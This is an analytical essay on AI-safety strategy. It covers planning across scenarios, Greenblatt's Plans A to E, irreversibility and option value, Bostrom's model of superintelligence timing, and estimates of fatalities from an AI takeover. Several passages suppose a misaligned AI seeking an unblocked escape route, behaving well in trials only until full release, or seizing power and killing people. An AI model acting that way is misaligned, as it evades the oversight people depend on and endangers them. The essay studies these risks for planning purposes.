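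Some work helps in almost every scenario. A researcher who trains new people or builds an organisation doesn't have to decide in advance how hard alignment will be, and many technical ideas also apply across levels of difficulty. Such work can be better than a project designed for the steepest part of the curve.

Scenarios can also differ in how bad failure would be. Effort can be worth more in a scenario where failure would be much worse, even if it changes the odds less. For example, if alignment is easy, malicious people might also find it easy to get AI systems to do what they want. Work on preventing misuse would then be valuable in a scenario that looks safe to an alignment researcher.

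### A worked example with political appetite for regulation

Suppose the public's appetite for regulating AI, a, can be anywhere from 0 to 10, with lower values more likely. The probability density falls linearly from its maximum at a = 0 to zero at a = 10, so it is proportional to 10 − a.

A campaigner can do most when appetite is in the middle of the range. Any law that passes will be too weak if appetite is very low, and legislators will pass a good law without help if it is very high. We can model the effect of campaigning with the slope of a logistic curve centred on 5. The curve's scale, 1.5, sets how quickly the effect fades on either side.

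A campaigner who assumes they can make a difference would plan for an appetite of 5. Multiplying the likelihood curve by the usefulness curve moves the peak to about 4.2, because slightly lower values are more likely and effort is nearly as useful there.

The method makes more difference away from the middle. An appetite of 2 is four times as likely as an appetite of 8, and campaigning is equally effective at both, so plans for 2 deserve four times the weight. Someone looking only at effectiveness would weight them equally. About two thirds of the available impact lies below 5.

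The range from 4 to 6 contains about 35 percent of the impact and has a 20 percent chance of occurring. Effort in that range is unusually productive, but a campaigner who planned only for it would ignore almost two thirds of the good they could do. To cover two thirds of the impact, they would have to plan for the range from about 2.8 to 7.2, which has a 44 percent chance of occurring. Planning for a broader range would be less important if the two curves were narrower.

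### Reasons for assuming the worst

AI safety researchers often assume that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. They may do so because they weight scenarios by impact, but there are other possible reasons, and each needs different evidence to support it.

An intelligent opponent is the clearest reason to expect the worst. Suppose a safety measure blocks nine of the ten ways a misaligned AI could escape its operators. If the AI chose among the ten at random, the measure would remove 90 percent of the danger. But a capable AI that wants to escape will look for the tenth way, so the measure may remove almost none of it.

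The training process that produces an AI is different, because it isn't aimed at producing a dangerous system. If one training run in ten produces a misaligned AI, a method that reduces this to one in a hundred removes 90 percent of the danger, even though misaligned AIs remain possible. A pessimist about training therefore needs to show that misaligned systems are common among those that training might produce, not just that they are possible.

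Pessimism can also come from the number of things that have to go right. A hundred unrelated problems, each with only a 0.5 percent chance of causing a disaster, have about a 39 percent chance of causing at least one. Someone working on one of these far-fetched problems may agree that it probably won't cause a disaster.

Sometimes a worst-case assumption is only a way of finding a more general solution. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that protects messages in that case also protects them when nobody is listening. A comment under *The Power of Noise*, an essay on randomness in algorithms, explains that a part of a program that works for any input can be used anywhere, whereas if it works only when its inputs follow a certain distribution, such as 5 percent of one value and 7 percent of another, every other part has to preserve those proportions.

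But a harsh enough assumption can make a problem impossible to solve. Developers may be unable to guarantee that a language model will never give a harmful answer, even if they can make such answers rare. Researchers who insist on the guarantee might miss an imperfect method that would have worked well enough.

These distinctions matter when a critic calls a scenario unlikely. Someone who expects an intelligent opponent to bring the scenario about has to defend that prediction, but someone who chose it because their effort would achieve the most there can accept that it is unlikely and still defend their choice of where to work.

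### How assumptions multiply

Yudkowsky argues against acting as if a convenient assumption were true, even when every alternative looks hopeless. One of his reasons is that people rarely stop at one assumption. A planner might assume that governments will cooperate, then that companies will follow the rules, then that researchers will have enough time.

If five independent assumptions each have a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. After making the first assumption, the planner is preparing for a situation that has a 30 percent chance of being real. The second lowers that chance to 9 percent and the third to 2.7 percent. The planner may not notice, because each step seems no worse than the one before.

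Amber does something similar in the drone dialogue. When Coral explains why the project will probably fail, Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, since she can only win if Coral is wrong. She admits that she does this whenever victory looks unlikely enough. Coral can just about imagine someone doing it once in a lifetime, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness".

The assumptions might not be independent. For example, governments that cooperate on AI may also be better at making companies follow rules. The chance that several assumptions all hold can therefore be much higher than the product of their individual probabilities, though it can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one.

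A plan can also be the best available even if multiplying the probabilities of its assumptions gives a small number. If success requires five unlikely things, humanity's chances are poor, and even the best plan will depend on all five. Yudkowsky's practical complaint is that people lose track of how many unlikely assumptions they have made. Weighting by impact addresses this if the planner writes the probabilities down, but it doesn't help someone who makes the assumptions without noticing.

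A planner can also look for strategies that need fewer things to go right. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends considering several broad possibilities before working out the details of any one. Its example of a broad plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures and how each could turn out well. Barnett and Scher prefer a strategy called "Off Switch and Halt", which depends on the fewest conditions and has more than one way of succeeding.

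A plan is far more likely to succeed if it has more than one way to do so. If any one of the same five conditions were enough, the chance of success would be 83 percent instead of 0.24 percent. Real plans fall in between, and supposed alternatives often share a weakness. For example, two safety methods that both need a government to enforce them will fail together if no government does.

### Whether success would look like the assumption

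Yudkowsky also objects that if humanity survives, it probably won't be because someone's favourite assumption came true. He expects survival to depend on unforeseen luck, and on people who are ready to use it because they have kept an accurate picture of their situation.

Suppose there are 20 possible strokes of luck, each with an independent 1 percent chance of happening. Someone who prepares for only one has at most a 1 percent chance of benefiting. The chance that at least one happens is about 18 percent, so a person with general skills who could use only half of them would still have roughly a 9 percent chance of benefiting.

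One commenter on Ladish's post compares this approach to tidying up a program when nobody knows where the bugs are. Another summarises Yudkowsky's preferred strategy as continuing safety work that does no harm if its assumptions are wrong, in the hope of an unexpected chance to use it.

General preparation may not be good enough, which weakens this objection. Some opportunities are useful only to people who have already spent years on a particular method, which they had to choose before knowing whether it would work. If specialists are 20 times as likely as generalists to make use of an opportunity, specialising could be the better bet in the example above.

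Some people in a group can specialise while others keep their options open. But this works only if the specialists know that their assumption is a bet. A researcher who treats it as fact may ignore evidence that another method has become more promising.

### When a desperate plan does harm

Someone proposing a desperate plan may say that it can't do harm, because humanity is doomed anyway if the plan's assumption is false. Yudkowsky replies that such plans usually do harm, partly by taking resources from more realistic work.

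Suppose the assumption has a 5 percent chance of being true. If it is true, the plan raises humanity's chance of success by 10 percentage points. If it is false, the plan lowers that chance by 1 point, perhaps by causing a scandal that discredits other safety work. The expected change is

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45 points

The planner who says humanity is doomed anyway counts the 1-point loss as zero, and so expects a gain of 0.5 points. A loss of just over 0.5 points would cancel that gain.

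But if humanity has almost no chance when the assumption is false, the plan can't reduce that chance by much. If the chance is 0.3 percent, the plan loses at most 0.285 percentage points on average, which is less than it gains. Whether the plan is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether the chance without the plan is 0.3 percent or 1 percent, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

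The planner probably overestimates the benefit as well. According to a commenter on Ladish's post, Yudkowsky thinks a plan is far less likely to work than the planner imagines, even when its assumptions hold.

On the earlier worry about a few reckless people, Ladish adds that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. Ladish's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The example is not very reassuring, because although the cult fell far short of its aims, the attack killed more than a dozen people.

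### Steps that any success requires

Playing to your outs, as Ladish uses the phrase, involves working on steps that any success requires and not relying on what Yudkowsky calls "comfortable improbabilities".

Suppose success requires a reliable way to check an AI system's goals, a company willing to use it, and enough security to prevent anyone from stealing the system and running it without the check. If each has an independent 30 percent chance, the overall chance is 2.7 percent. A researcher who raises the chance of finding a reliable check to 40 percent raises the overall chance to 3.6 percent. The work is useful even though each of the other two conditions will probably not be met, and the researcher doesn't have to pretend that they will be.

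A comfortable improbability is an assumption that makes a particular plan work but that humanity could succeed without. For example, a researcher might assume that the leading AI company will adopt the researcher's method of checking an AI's goals. If another method would work just as well, success doesn't depend on that assumption, and the researcher may have chosen it mainly because it makes their work seem important.

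To tell the two apart, a planner can ask whether every way of succeeding requires the condition. Broad conditions are more likely to pass this test than specific ones. For example, humanity probably needs some way to avoid running a dangerous system, but not necessarily any particular treaty, company or technique.

The test requires the planner to know all the ways of succeeding, and several commenters doubt that anyone does. One of them, Joe_Collman, suggests that people who want to play to their outs should first imagine someone repeatedly screaming at them that they don't know all their outs. People can easily make the unstated assumption that nobody has found a better approach, just by forgetting to ask.

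For example, harmful ways of delaying AI may seem reasonable to someone who hasn't considered that another researcher might be close to a solution.

Ladish replies that in most futures where humanity wins, some people will probably have worked out a way to win and followed it. Another commenter thinks the more serious problem is that people currently have no workable plans and mistake bad ones for good ones.

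Ladish's distinction holds despite the commenters' objection, but the objection limits what the distinction can justify. Believing that a step is necessary is a good reason to do ordinary, harmless work on it, but a much weaker reason to do something that would be disastrous if the belief were wrong.

### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) applies similar reasoning to political will, meaning how much governments and companies are willing to do about the danger of misaligned AI. Greenblatt describes five scenarios, including a Plan E not named in the title.

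| Plan | Political will | Time or resources for safety work | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and let AI capabilities grow slowly |
| B | The US government secures extra time | 1 to 3 years | Concentrate on safety |
| C | A leading AI company is willing to use its lead | 2 to 9 months | Hand work over to AI systems quickly, even if the arrangement is makeshift |
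| D | A small team inside a company cares, with little support | Limited computing power | Get useful research out of AI systems and prepare a handover that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none | Build political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. Plan A is the safest plan but needs the most political will. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D instead, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have a critical role.

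The logistic curve explains part of this choice. At a 7 percent risk, the curve's slope, p(1 − p), is about 0.07, and even perfect safety work couldn't reduce the risk by more than 7 points. At a 75 percent risk, the slope is about 0.19, so a unit of progress reduces the risk almost three times as much. If slope were the only consideration, Plan E would deserve more effort than Plan A, and a plan with a risk near 50 percent would deserve the most.

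A scenario's probability matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Plan A has a 5 percent chance of happening and a plan with a 40 percent takeover risk has a 40 percent chance of happening. Multiplying each plan's probability by its slope gives about 0.003 for Plan A and 0.096 for the other plan, so a unit of progress is about 29 times as valuable for the other plan.

Another reason to prefer C and D to E is that work on them is more tractable. Under Plan D, a small team can still run experiments and choose how to use its computing power. Hardly anyone could use a better safety method under Plan E, so inventing one may achieve little. This is presumably why Greenblatt would focus on political will in that scenario.

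Political will changes which plan happens, while technical work mostly lowers the risk within a plan. Moving from Plan E to Plan A would reduce the risk by 68 points, so even a 1 percent chance of causing that move lowers the expected risk by 0.68 points. Campaigners could therefore do more good than technical researchers even if they don't expect to succeed. The comparison depends on how likely campaigns are to change anything, which is much harder to estimate than the size of the benefit.

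AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes in detail how a version of Plan A might happen. In its scenario, the United States and China act decisively, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the proposal an arms control deal in which the two countries would jointly regulate advanced AI so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners.

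Greenblatt is one of six named co-authors of *AI 2040*. His co-authorship is compatible with giving priority to Plans C and D, because the AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Someone can campaign for an agreement they think is unlikely. But they would be making a mistake if they neglected safety work inside AI companies because an agreement would make it less urgent.

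## How irreversibility changes the calculation

Most of Greenblatt's plans give up speed to gain time for safety work. The value of that trade depends partly on whether people could correct a mistake.

### Degrees of irreversibility

Some decisions are expensive to undo, but not impossible. The OECD mentions investment in fishing fleets in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. A fishing boat has little other use, so an owner who regrets buying one loses much of the money. Similarly, a hospital that has let AI systems run its scheduling for ten years could go back to human staff, but it would have to hire and train them first.

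Other decisions are practically permanent: they could be reversed in principle, but nobody has the means to do it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, people download copies, and nobody can recall them all. An AI takeover could also be practically permanent.

Extinction leaves nobody to attempt a reversal. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) points out that people often treat "existential risk" and "extinction risk" as synonyms, although Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers a misaligned AI that takes over and permanently disempowers humans without killing them all.

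### Disasters that teach

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber sold its self-driving division two years later, and other companies had a strong reason to avoid the same mistake. The death was terrible, but people could learn from it.

Much of engineering depends on surviving failures. Suppose each new design has a 10 percent chance of failing badly. Over ten designs, the chance of at least one bad failure is about 65 percent. If engineers can study each failure and fix its cause, they may still end up with a safe technology. If they can't recover from a bad failure, they have about a 35 percent chance of getting through all ten designs.

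Learning from a failure is also useful only if someone has the power to act on it. The survivors of a takeover might understand exactly what had gone wrong and be unable to do anything about it. So a practically permanent failure can end useful learning almost as completely as extinction does.

### The value of keeping options open

Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) worked out how a planner should treat an irreversible decision when more information is coming. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered irreversible development. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not risk-averse, because they plan as if no more information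 will come.

Suppose a company has an AI system that has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Deploying it now is worth 100 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, so the expected value is 80. The company could instead wait until it knows whether the system is safe. If it is safe, the company would deploy it for a value of 90, because the delay reduces the value by 10. If it isn't, the company would keep it switched off for a value of 50. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82.

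| Situation | Deploy now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad deployment is final, and waiting shows whether the system is safe | 80 | 82 | Wait |
| The company can undo a bad deployment and get back to 50 | 90 | 82 | Deploy |
| A bad deployment is final, and waiting teaches nothing | 80 | 72 | Deploy |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row, where the decision is uncertain, a mistake can't be undone, and there is something to learn. The OECD lists the same three conditions.

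Quasi-option value is economists' term for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting and then deploying would be worth 72 without learning, but waiting is worth 82 with it, so the quasi-option value is 10. Delay also reduces the value by 8, so the net advantage of waiting is only 2.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, say that the economist Freeman confused these two numbers. In their basic model, information can't have negative value, but waiting for it can still be a mistake. If the system in the example were 90 percent likely to be safe, deploying now would be worth 90 and waiting 86, although the information would still be worth 5. Arrow and Fisher said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which a planner then weighs against the costs as usual, so an irreversible action can still be the right choice.

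The example favors waiting because it assumes a perfect test. If the test missed some unsafe systems, it would have to catch at least 80 percent of them for waiting to be worthwhile. If it caught them all but also raised false alarms, waiting would be worthwhile only if the test rejected no more than about 6 percent of safe systems. Reversibility matters just as much. Even a 20 percent chance of undoing a bad deployment would raise the value of deploying now to 82 and eliminate the advantage of waiting.

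### When the result fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise linearly with the size of the project. The decision whether to deploy a system may be close to all-or-nothing, but developers can vary how quickly they train the next one and how many people get access.

*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews a mathematical condition that Larry Epstein gave in 1980 for deciding whether the prospect of learning should make a planner commit less now or more. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm buys machines today and hires workers later, once it knows the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm buys fewer machines than it would without the prospect of learning, and responds to a high price by hiring. If they can't, the firm may buy more machines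 so that it can profit if the price is high. An AI company might build data centres early for the same reason.

Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. Gollier, Jullien and Treich showed in 2000 that, in one common family of models, people who expect better information later take fewer precautions today if they dislike risk strongly enough. They expect less uncertainty later, so they have less reason to protect themselves against it now.

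Narain and colleagues reply that these conditions are sufficient for the result, but that it may still hold without them. They argue that it holds in the example of the firm once "flexibility" is better defined, and that the two real exceptions they find are rather special. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the result fails when people are unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. The result holds if information is worth more to a planner who has kept more options open.

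A more practical problem for AI is that waiting may not produce the information. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning. In their example, a company has to drill wells off California to find out how much oil is there. If people can learn the consequences of development only by developing, the case for some development gets stronger, but a few exploratory wells may be enough. The closest equivalent for AI is a small trial that the company can stop, which may reveal much of what a full release would. A trial is less informative if the AI system can tell it from a full release and behaves well only until then.

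### When delay is irreversible too

A rival may deploy its own system while a careful company waits. Suppose this would leave an expected value of 60, because the rival takes less care. If the chance of it happening is r, waiting is worth

82(1 − r) + 60r = 82 − 22r

This falls below 80 once r exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. The threshold depends heavily on how badly the company expects its rival's deployment to go. If the rival's deployment would leave only 20, a chance of just over 3 percent would make waiting a mistake. If it would leave 80, waiting would never be the worse choice. Two companies that each consider the other reckless could therefore both rush to deploy, even if they are equally careful.

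*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both to limit the danger and to stay ahead of a rival. In the model, a regulator caps the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of control and allows each AI milestone to arrive at most 12 months late, roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need to catch up. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it can take at most 30.

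Without further safety research, the most capable system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. The company would have to halve the danger nearly six times to bring it under the cap. If it used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take at least 17.2 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as this, even 30 months spent entirely on it would not be enough, and no policy could keep both promises.

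Gan proposes doing safety research first and then following the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can follow the schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, leaving more for safety work. One version of this policy has an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

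The 75 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. They show that a delay can be worth a lot and still have a limit. A pause removes the danger of training stronger systems while it lasts, but the systems already in use remain dangerous.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

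Delay can also cause permanent losses that don't involve rivals. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. If a safe superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 62 million deaths that nothing done later could reverse.

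Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have an average of about 40 years left. He assumes that with superintelligence they would die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give them an average of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

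The more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of a fatal launch today, and r the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. The launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. For an initial risk of 50 percent, this works out as follows:

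| Reduction in the remaining risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because there is little point in waiting for very slow research, and very fast research is soon done.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system is ready, because researchers can then study the actual system. In a model that includes this effect, the best policy is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the model also includes safety tests, the best plan is to leave the launch date open, launching soon if the tests go well and continuing to work if they don't. This is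 another example of option value, and Bostrom points out that the tests are only worth having if decision-makers respond to the results.

Bostrom also lists ways delay could become permanent. A short moratorium could become a ban, especially if a worldwide enforcement system left nowhere for development to continue. Or each new group of leaders could find reasons to put off the launch. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries about it more if a single authority controls the timing.

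### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom finds this startling from a philosopher known for stressing the vast number of people who could live in the future. Haggstrom also objects that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He thinks most would react with disbelief if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He adds that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, but Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

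Bostrom acknowledges that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he defends the view as one possible component of a more complex ethics, worth studying separately. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it is less reassuring when the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that the analogy is appropriate only if future generations don't count.

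The clearest gap in the simple model is that it leaves out irreversibility, because it counts only the life-years of people alive today. In this model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as a certainty that 97 percent of people die and the rest live for 1,400 years. The second outcome would be a colossal disaster, but the more than 200 million survivors could have children and rebuild, whereas extinction would be permanent.

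Including future generations makes the best delay much longer. Suppose a planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and dangers other than AI have a 0.1 percent chance of ending it each year. Each year of waiting then carries a 0.1 percent chance of loss, rather than the 2.5 percent that comes from individual deaths. If the risk from launching AI starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay rises from about 9 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to 0.9 percent.

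Even this planner eventually accepts some risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. So developers who are trying to stay alive might still launch much earlier than would be best for future generations.

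### Precaution and maximin

All these calculations need probabilities, and nobody has reliable ones. Precautionary rules are meant to work without them. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe.

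Maximin, which is more precise, recommends the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In the deployment example, the worst outcome is 0 for deploying now and 50 for waiting, so maximin recommends waiting. It would do so even if the system were 99.9 percent likely to be safe, which is why few people accept it as a general rule.

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made sense only in unusual circumstances. Stephen Gardiner took over Rawls's three conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) and added a fourth:

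- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Human extinction is as unacceptable as an outcome can be. Whether AI could realistically cause it is disputed, but so many researchers take the possibility seriously that it is hard to dismiss as fantasy. The probabilities are certainly unreliable. Some experts dismiss the risk, while Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. But having unreliable probabilities is not the same as complete ignorance, and someone who trusts the lowest estimates has little reason to use maximin.

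The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person who expects humanity to get the benefits of AI eventually may not care much about getting them ten years sooner, but a person with a terminal illness has strong reason to care. If delay turned into a permanent ban, everyone would lose the gains, which could be enormous.

Maximin also supports caution only if the cautious option guarantees an outcome better than 0. If a rival may deploy an unsafe system, the worst outcome of waiting is also 0, and the rule favors neither waiting nor deploying. The conditions for using maximin therefore fit a joint decision by all the leading developers much better than a decision by one of them.

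The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects more generally that precautions carry risks of their own, so a strict rule against taking risks forbids both action and inaction. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he still supports a narrower kind of precaution. He argues that society should be willing to pay something to keep its options open when harms are irreversible, much as people pay for insurance. It should also consider catastrophic harms even when they are unlikely, and may reasonably pay for a margin of safety against them.

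Sunstein separates the two because irreversibility alone is little reason for precaution. A wasted afternoon can't be recovered, but preventing one doesn't require a special rule. In a later article, *Maximin* (2020), he warns that a rule focused on the worst case can also rule out "miracles", meaning unlikely but extraordinary benefits. A cure for ageing would surely count. Sunstein's version of precaution seems the most useful of these for AI because it weighs the value of flexibility against the drawbacks of caution.

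### The objection from tiny probabilities

Concern about unlikely catastrophes can become excessive. In a 2013 paper that Haggstrom quotes, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. This follows if about 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, since 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ is 100 million. But by the same reasoning, anyone who can describe a remotely possible way to save humanity could justify demanding unlimited resources. Haggstrom was "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally as a guide to policy.

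One reply is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. A 1 percent chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today means 80 million expected deaths, which is ample reason to act even without counting future people. This answers the objection for society as a whole, but less obviously for an individual researcher whose work might lower the risk by a millionth.

Small individual effects are normal in large projects, however, as they are in voting. If 10,000 people together reduce the risk by one percentage point, each reduces it by an average of one in a million. The objection is stronger when the whole project is unlikely to work than when each person makes a small contribution to something likely to work.

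Another proposal is to ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate dangers, each with a chance of one in two million, add up to a risk of about 0.05 percent. Each danger falls below the cutoff even though the total is well above it, and there is no natural way to decide how finely to divide a risk.

The vast estimates of future lives at stake may also be too high. *The Paradox of Doom* explains that a steady risk of extinction acts like a discount rate, because later benefits count only if humanity survives to enjoy them. Suppose every century has the same risk of extinction and the same value if humanity survives it. Removing the risk for this century alone then adds exactly one century's worth of value, because the later risks remain. To save anything like 10¹⁶ lives, an action has to lower the risk permanently. Safe superintelligence might do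 that, but this is a large extra assumption.

Finally, any action that saves the future in one speculative story ruins it in another. A campaign to slow AI down might prevent extinction, or it might push development into secret military projects. Without evidence about which is more likely, the size of the stakes is no reason to favour or oppose the campaign. Planners still need to look for that evidence, but they can't justify an action just by claiming that more is at stake.

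### Planning before and after the point of no return

In the deployment example, there is a 20 percent chance that a system deployed now is unsafe. Suppose people can repair the damage afterwards, but only enough to bring the value back to 30. One contingency plan would improve the repair, raising the value to 40. Another would catch half of all bad deployments early and bring the value back to 50 in those cases.

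If repair is possible, the repair plan is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the early plan is worth the same, 0.2 × 0.5 × (50 − 30) = 2. If repair is impossible and an uncaught failure is worth 0, the repair plan is worth nothing, while the early plan is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 50 = 5.

Irreversibility removes the value of contingency plans for recovering after the point of no return, and raises the value of plans that act before it, because no later plan can make up for their failure.

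Planners rarely know whether a failure would be permanent. If they put the chance at 80 percent, the repair plan is worth 0.4 and the early plan is worth 4.4. A repair plan that costs very little might still be worth having, but the early plan should get most of the money.

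## Better and worse failures, and whether they can be influenced

According to the argument from helplessness, damage limitation is useless. This is true only if all permanent failures are about equally bad or nobody can influence which one occurs.

### How much failures can differ

If alignment fails, humanity could die out, or it could survive without control over its future, in comfort or in conditions closer to those of zoo animals. AI systems could also cause enormous suffering, perhaps by carrying out threats or by creating vast numbers of minds that feel pain. If success is worth 100 and extinction 0, comfortable survival without control falls somewhere in between, and a future full of suffering is worth less than 0.

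How someone scores survival depends on what they care about. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might give 50 or more to an outcome in which billions of people live long, pleasant lives under an AI's rule. Someone who cares about everything a free civilisation could build across billions of galaxies might give it less than 1, because the survivors would have only one star. Both can agree that vast suffering is worse than extinction, so the claim that all failures are equally bad is hard to defend on either view. Its defenders would do better to argue that the worst failures are too unlikely to matter, or that nobody can influence them.

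Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of success and every failure means extinction, so the expected value of the future is 50. A plan to improve failure takes people away from alignment research and lowers the chance of success to 49 percent. The plan is worthwhile only if

0.49 × 100 + 0.51F > 50

so it has to raise the value of failure, F, from 0 to more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96. How hard that is depends on what the plan changes. The chances in this table all assume that failure has happened.

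| What the plan does | Change needed to make up for the lost point |
|---|---|
| Replaces extinction with survival worth 50 | 3.9 points more chance of survival |
| Replaces extinction with survival worth 20 | 9.8 points more chance of survival |
| Replaces extinction with survival worth 1 | Not possible, even if survival became certain |
| Makes an outcome worth −100 rarer, starting from 5 percent | 2.1 points less chance of it |
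| Makes an outcome worth −1,000 rarer, starting from 5 percent | 0.3 points less chance of it |

Someone who values survival at 1 could therefore still want a plan against suffering. Such a plan only has to shift the odds slightly, but nobody has a good way to measure how likely these outcomes are or to check whether a plan has made them less likely. A plan that takes nobody away from alignment work doesn't have to meet this requirement.

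### Whether people would survive a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would on average kill about half of the people alive, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He warns that the notes are low-effort and the topic is very speculative.

AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would probably kill everyone as a by-product of industrial growth, for example by boiling the oceans. But Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would take almost none of the AIs' resources. They could move everyone into shelters, which would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. A delay that short would lose them less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually reach. For comparison, a billionth of the world's yearly economic output is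 about $100,000. So a very weak reason to spare people might be enough.

The AIs' reason to keep humans alive could be a preference picked up in training, or it could be trade. For example, an alien civilisation that cared about humans might offer the AIs something in return for keeping them alive. Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs have at least a weak reason at 85 percent, and the chance that a weak reason isn't enough at 20 percent. It might not be enough if the AIs are impatient, if several are competing to expand, or if they never get round to such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70 percent chance that weak motives save people. He also gives a 30 percent chance that the AIs have much stronger motives. His final estimate is a 15 percent chance that industrial growth causes extinction.

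People could also die in the takeover itself. Greenblatt guesses that this would kill a quarter of the population on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. AIs might also actively want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to death, which adds another 4 percent. All the causes together give roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. If humanity survives, about 35 percent of people would still die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

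A commenter on the notes finds the reasoning sensible but sees only a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would care about people even a little. The commenter argues that many things must go right for an AI to have real concern for people, and that if they had, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 12 percent, with everything else unchanged, lowers the chance that weak motives save people from about 70 percent to about 10 percent, so most of the disagreement is about whether AIs would care at all.

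Caring a little may not be enough either. Someone who likes tea slightly less than coffee may never buy tea. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI choosing between humanity and a galaxy might choose the galaxy every time. Greenblatt's argument depends on the AI being willing to give up a tiny share of whatever it had, and nobody knows whether training would produce that kind of caring.

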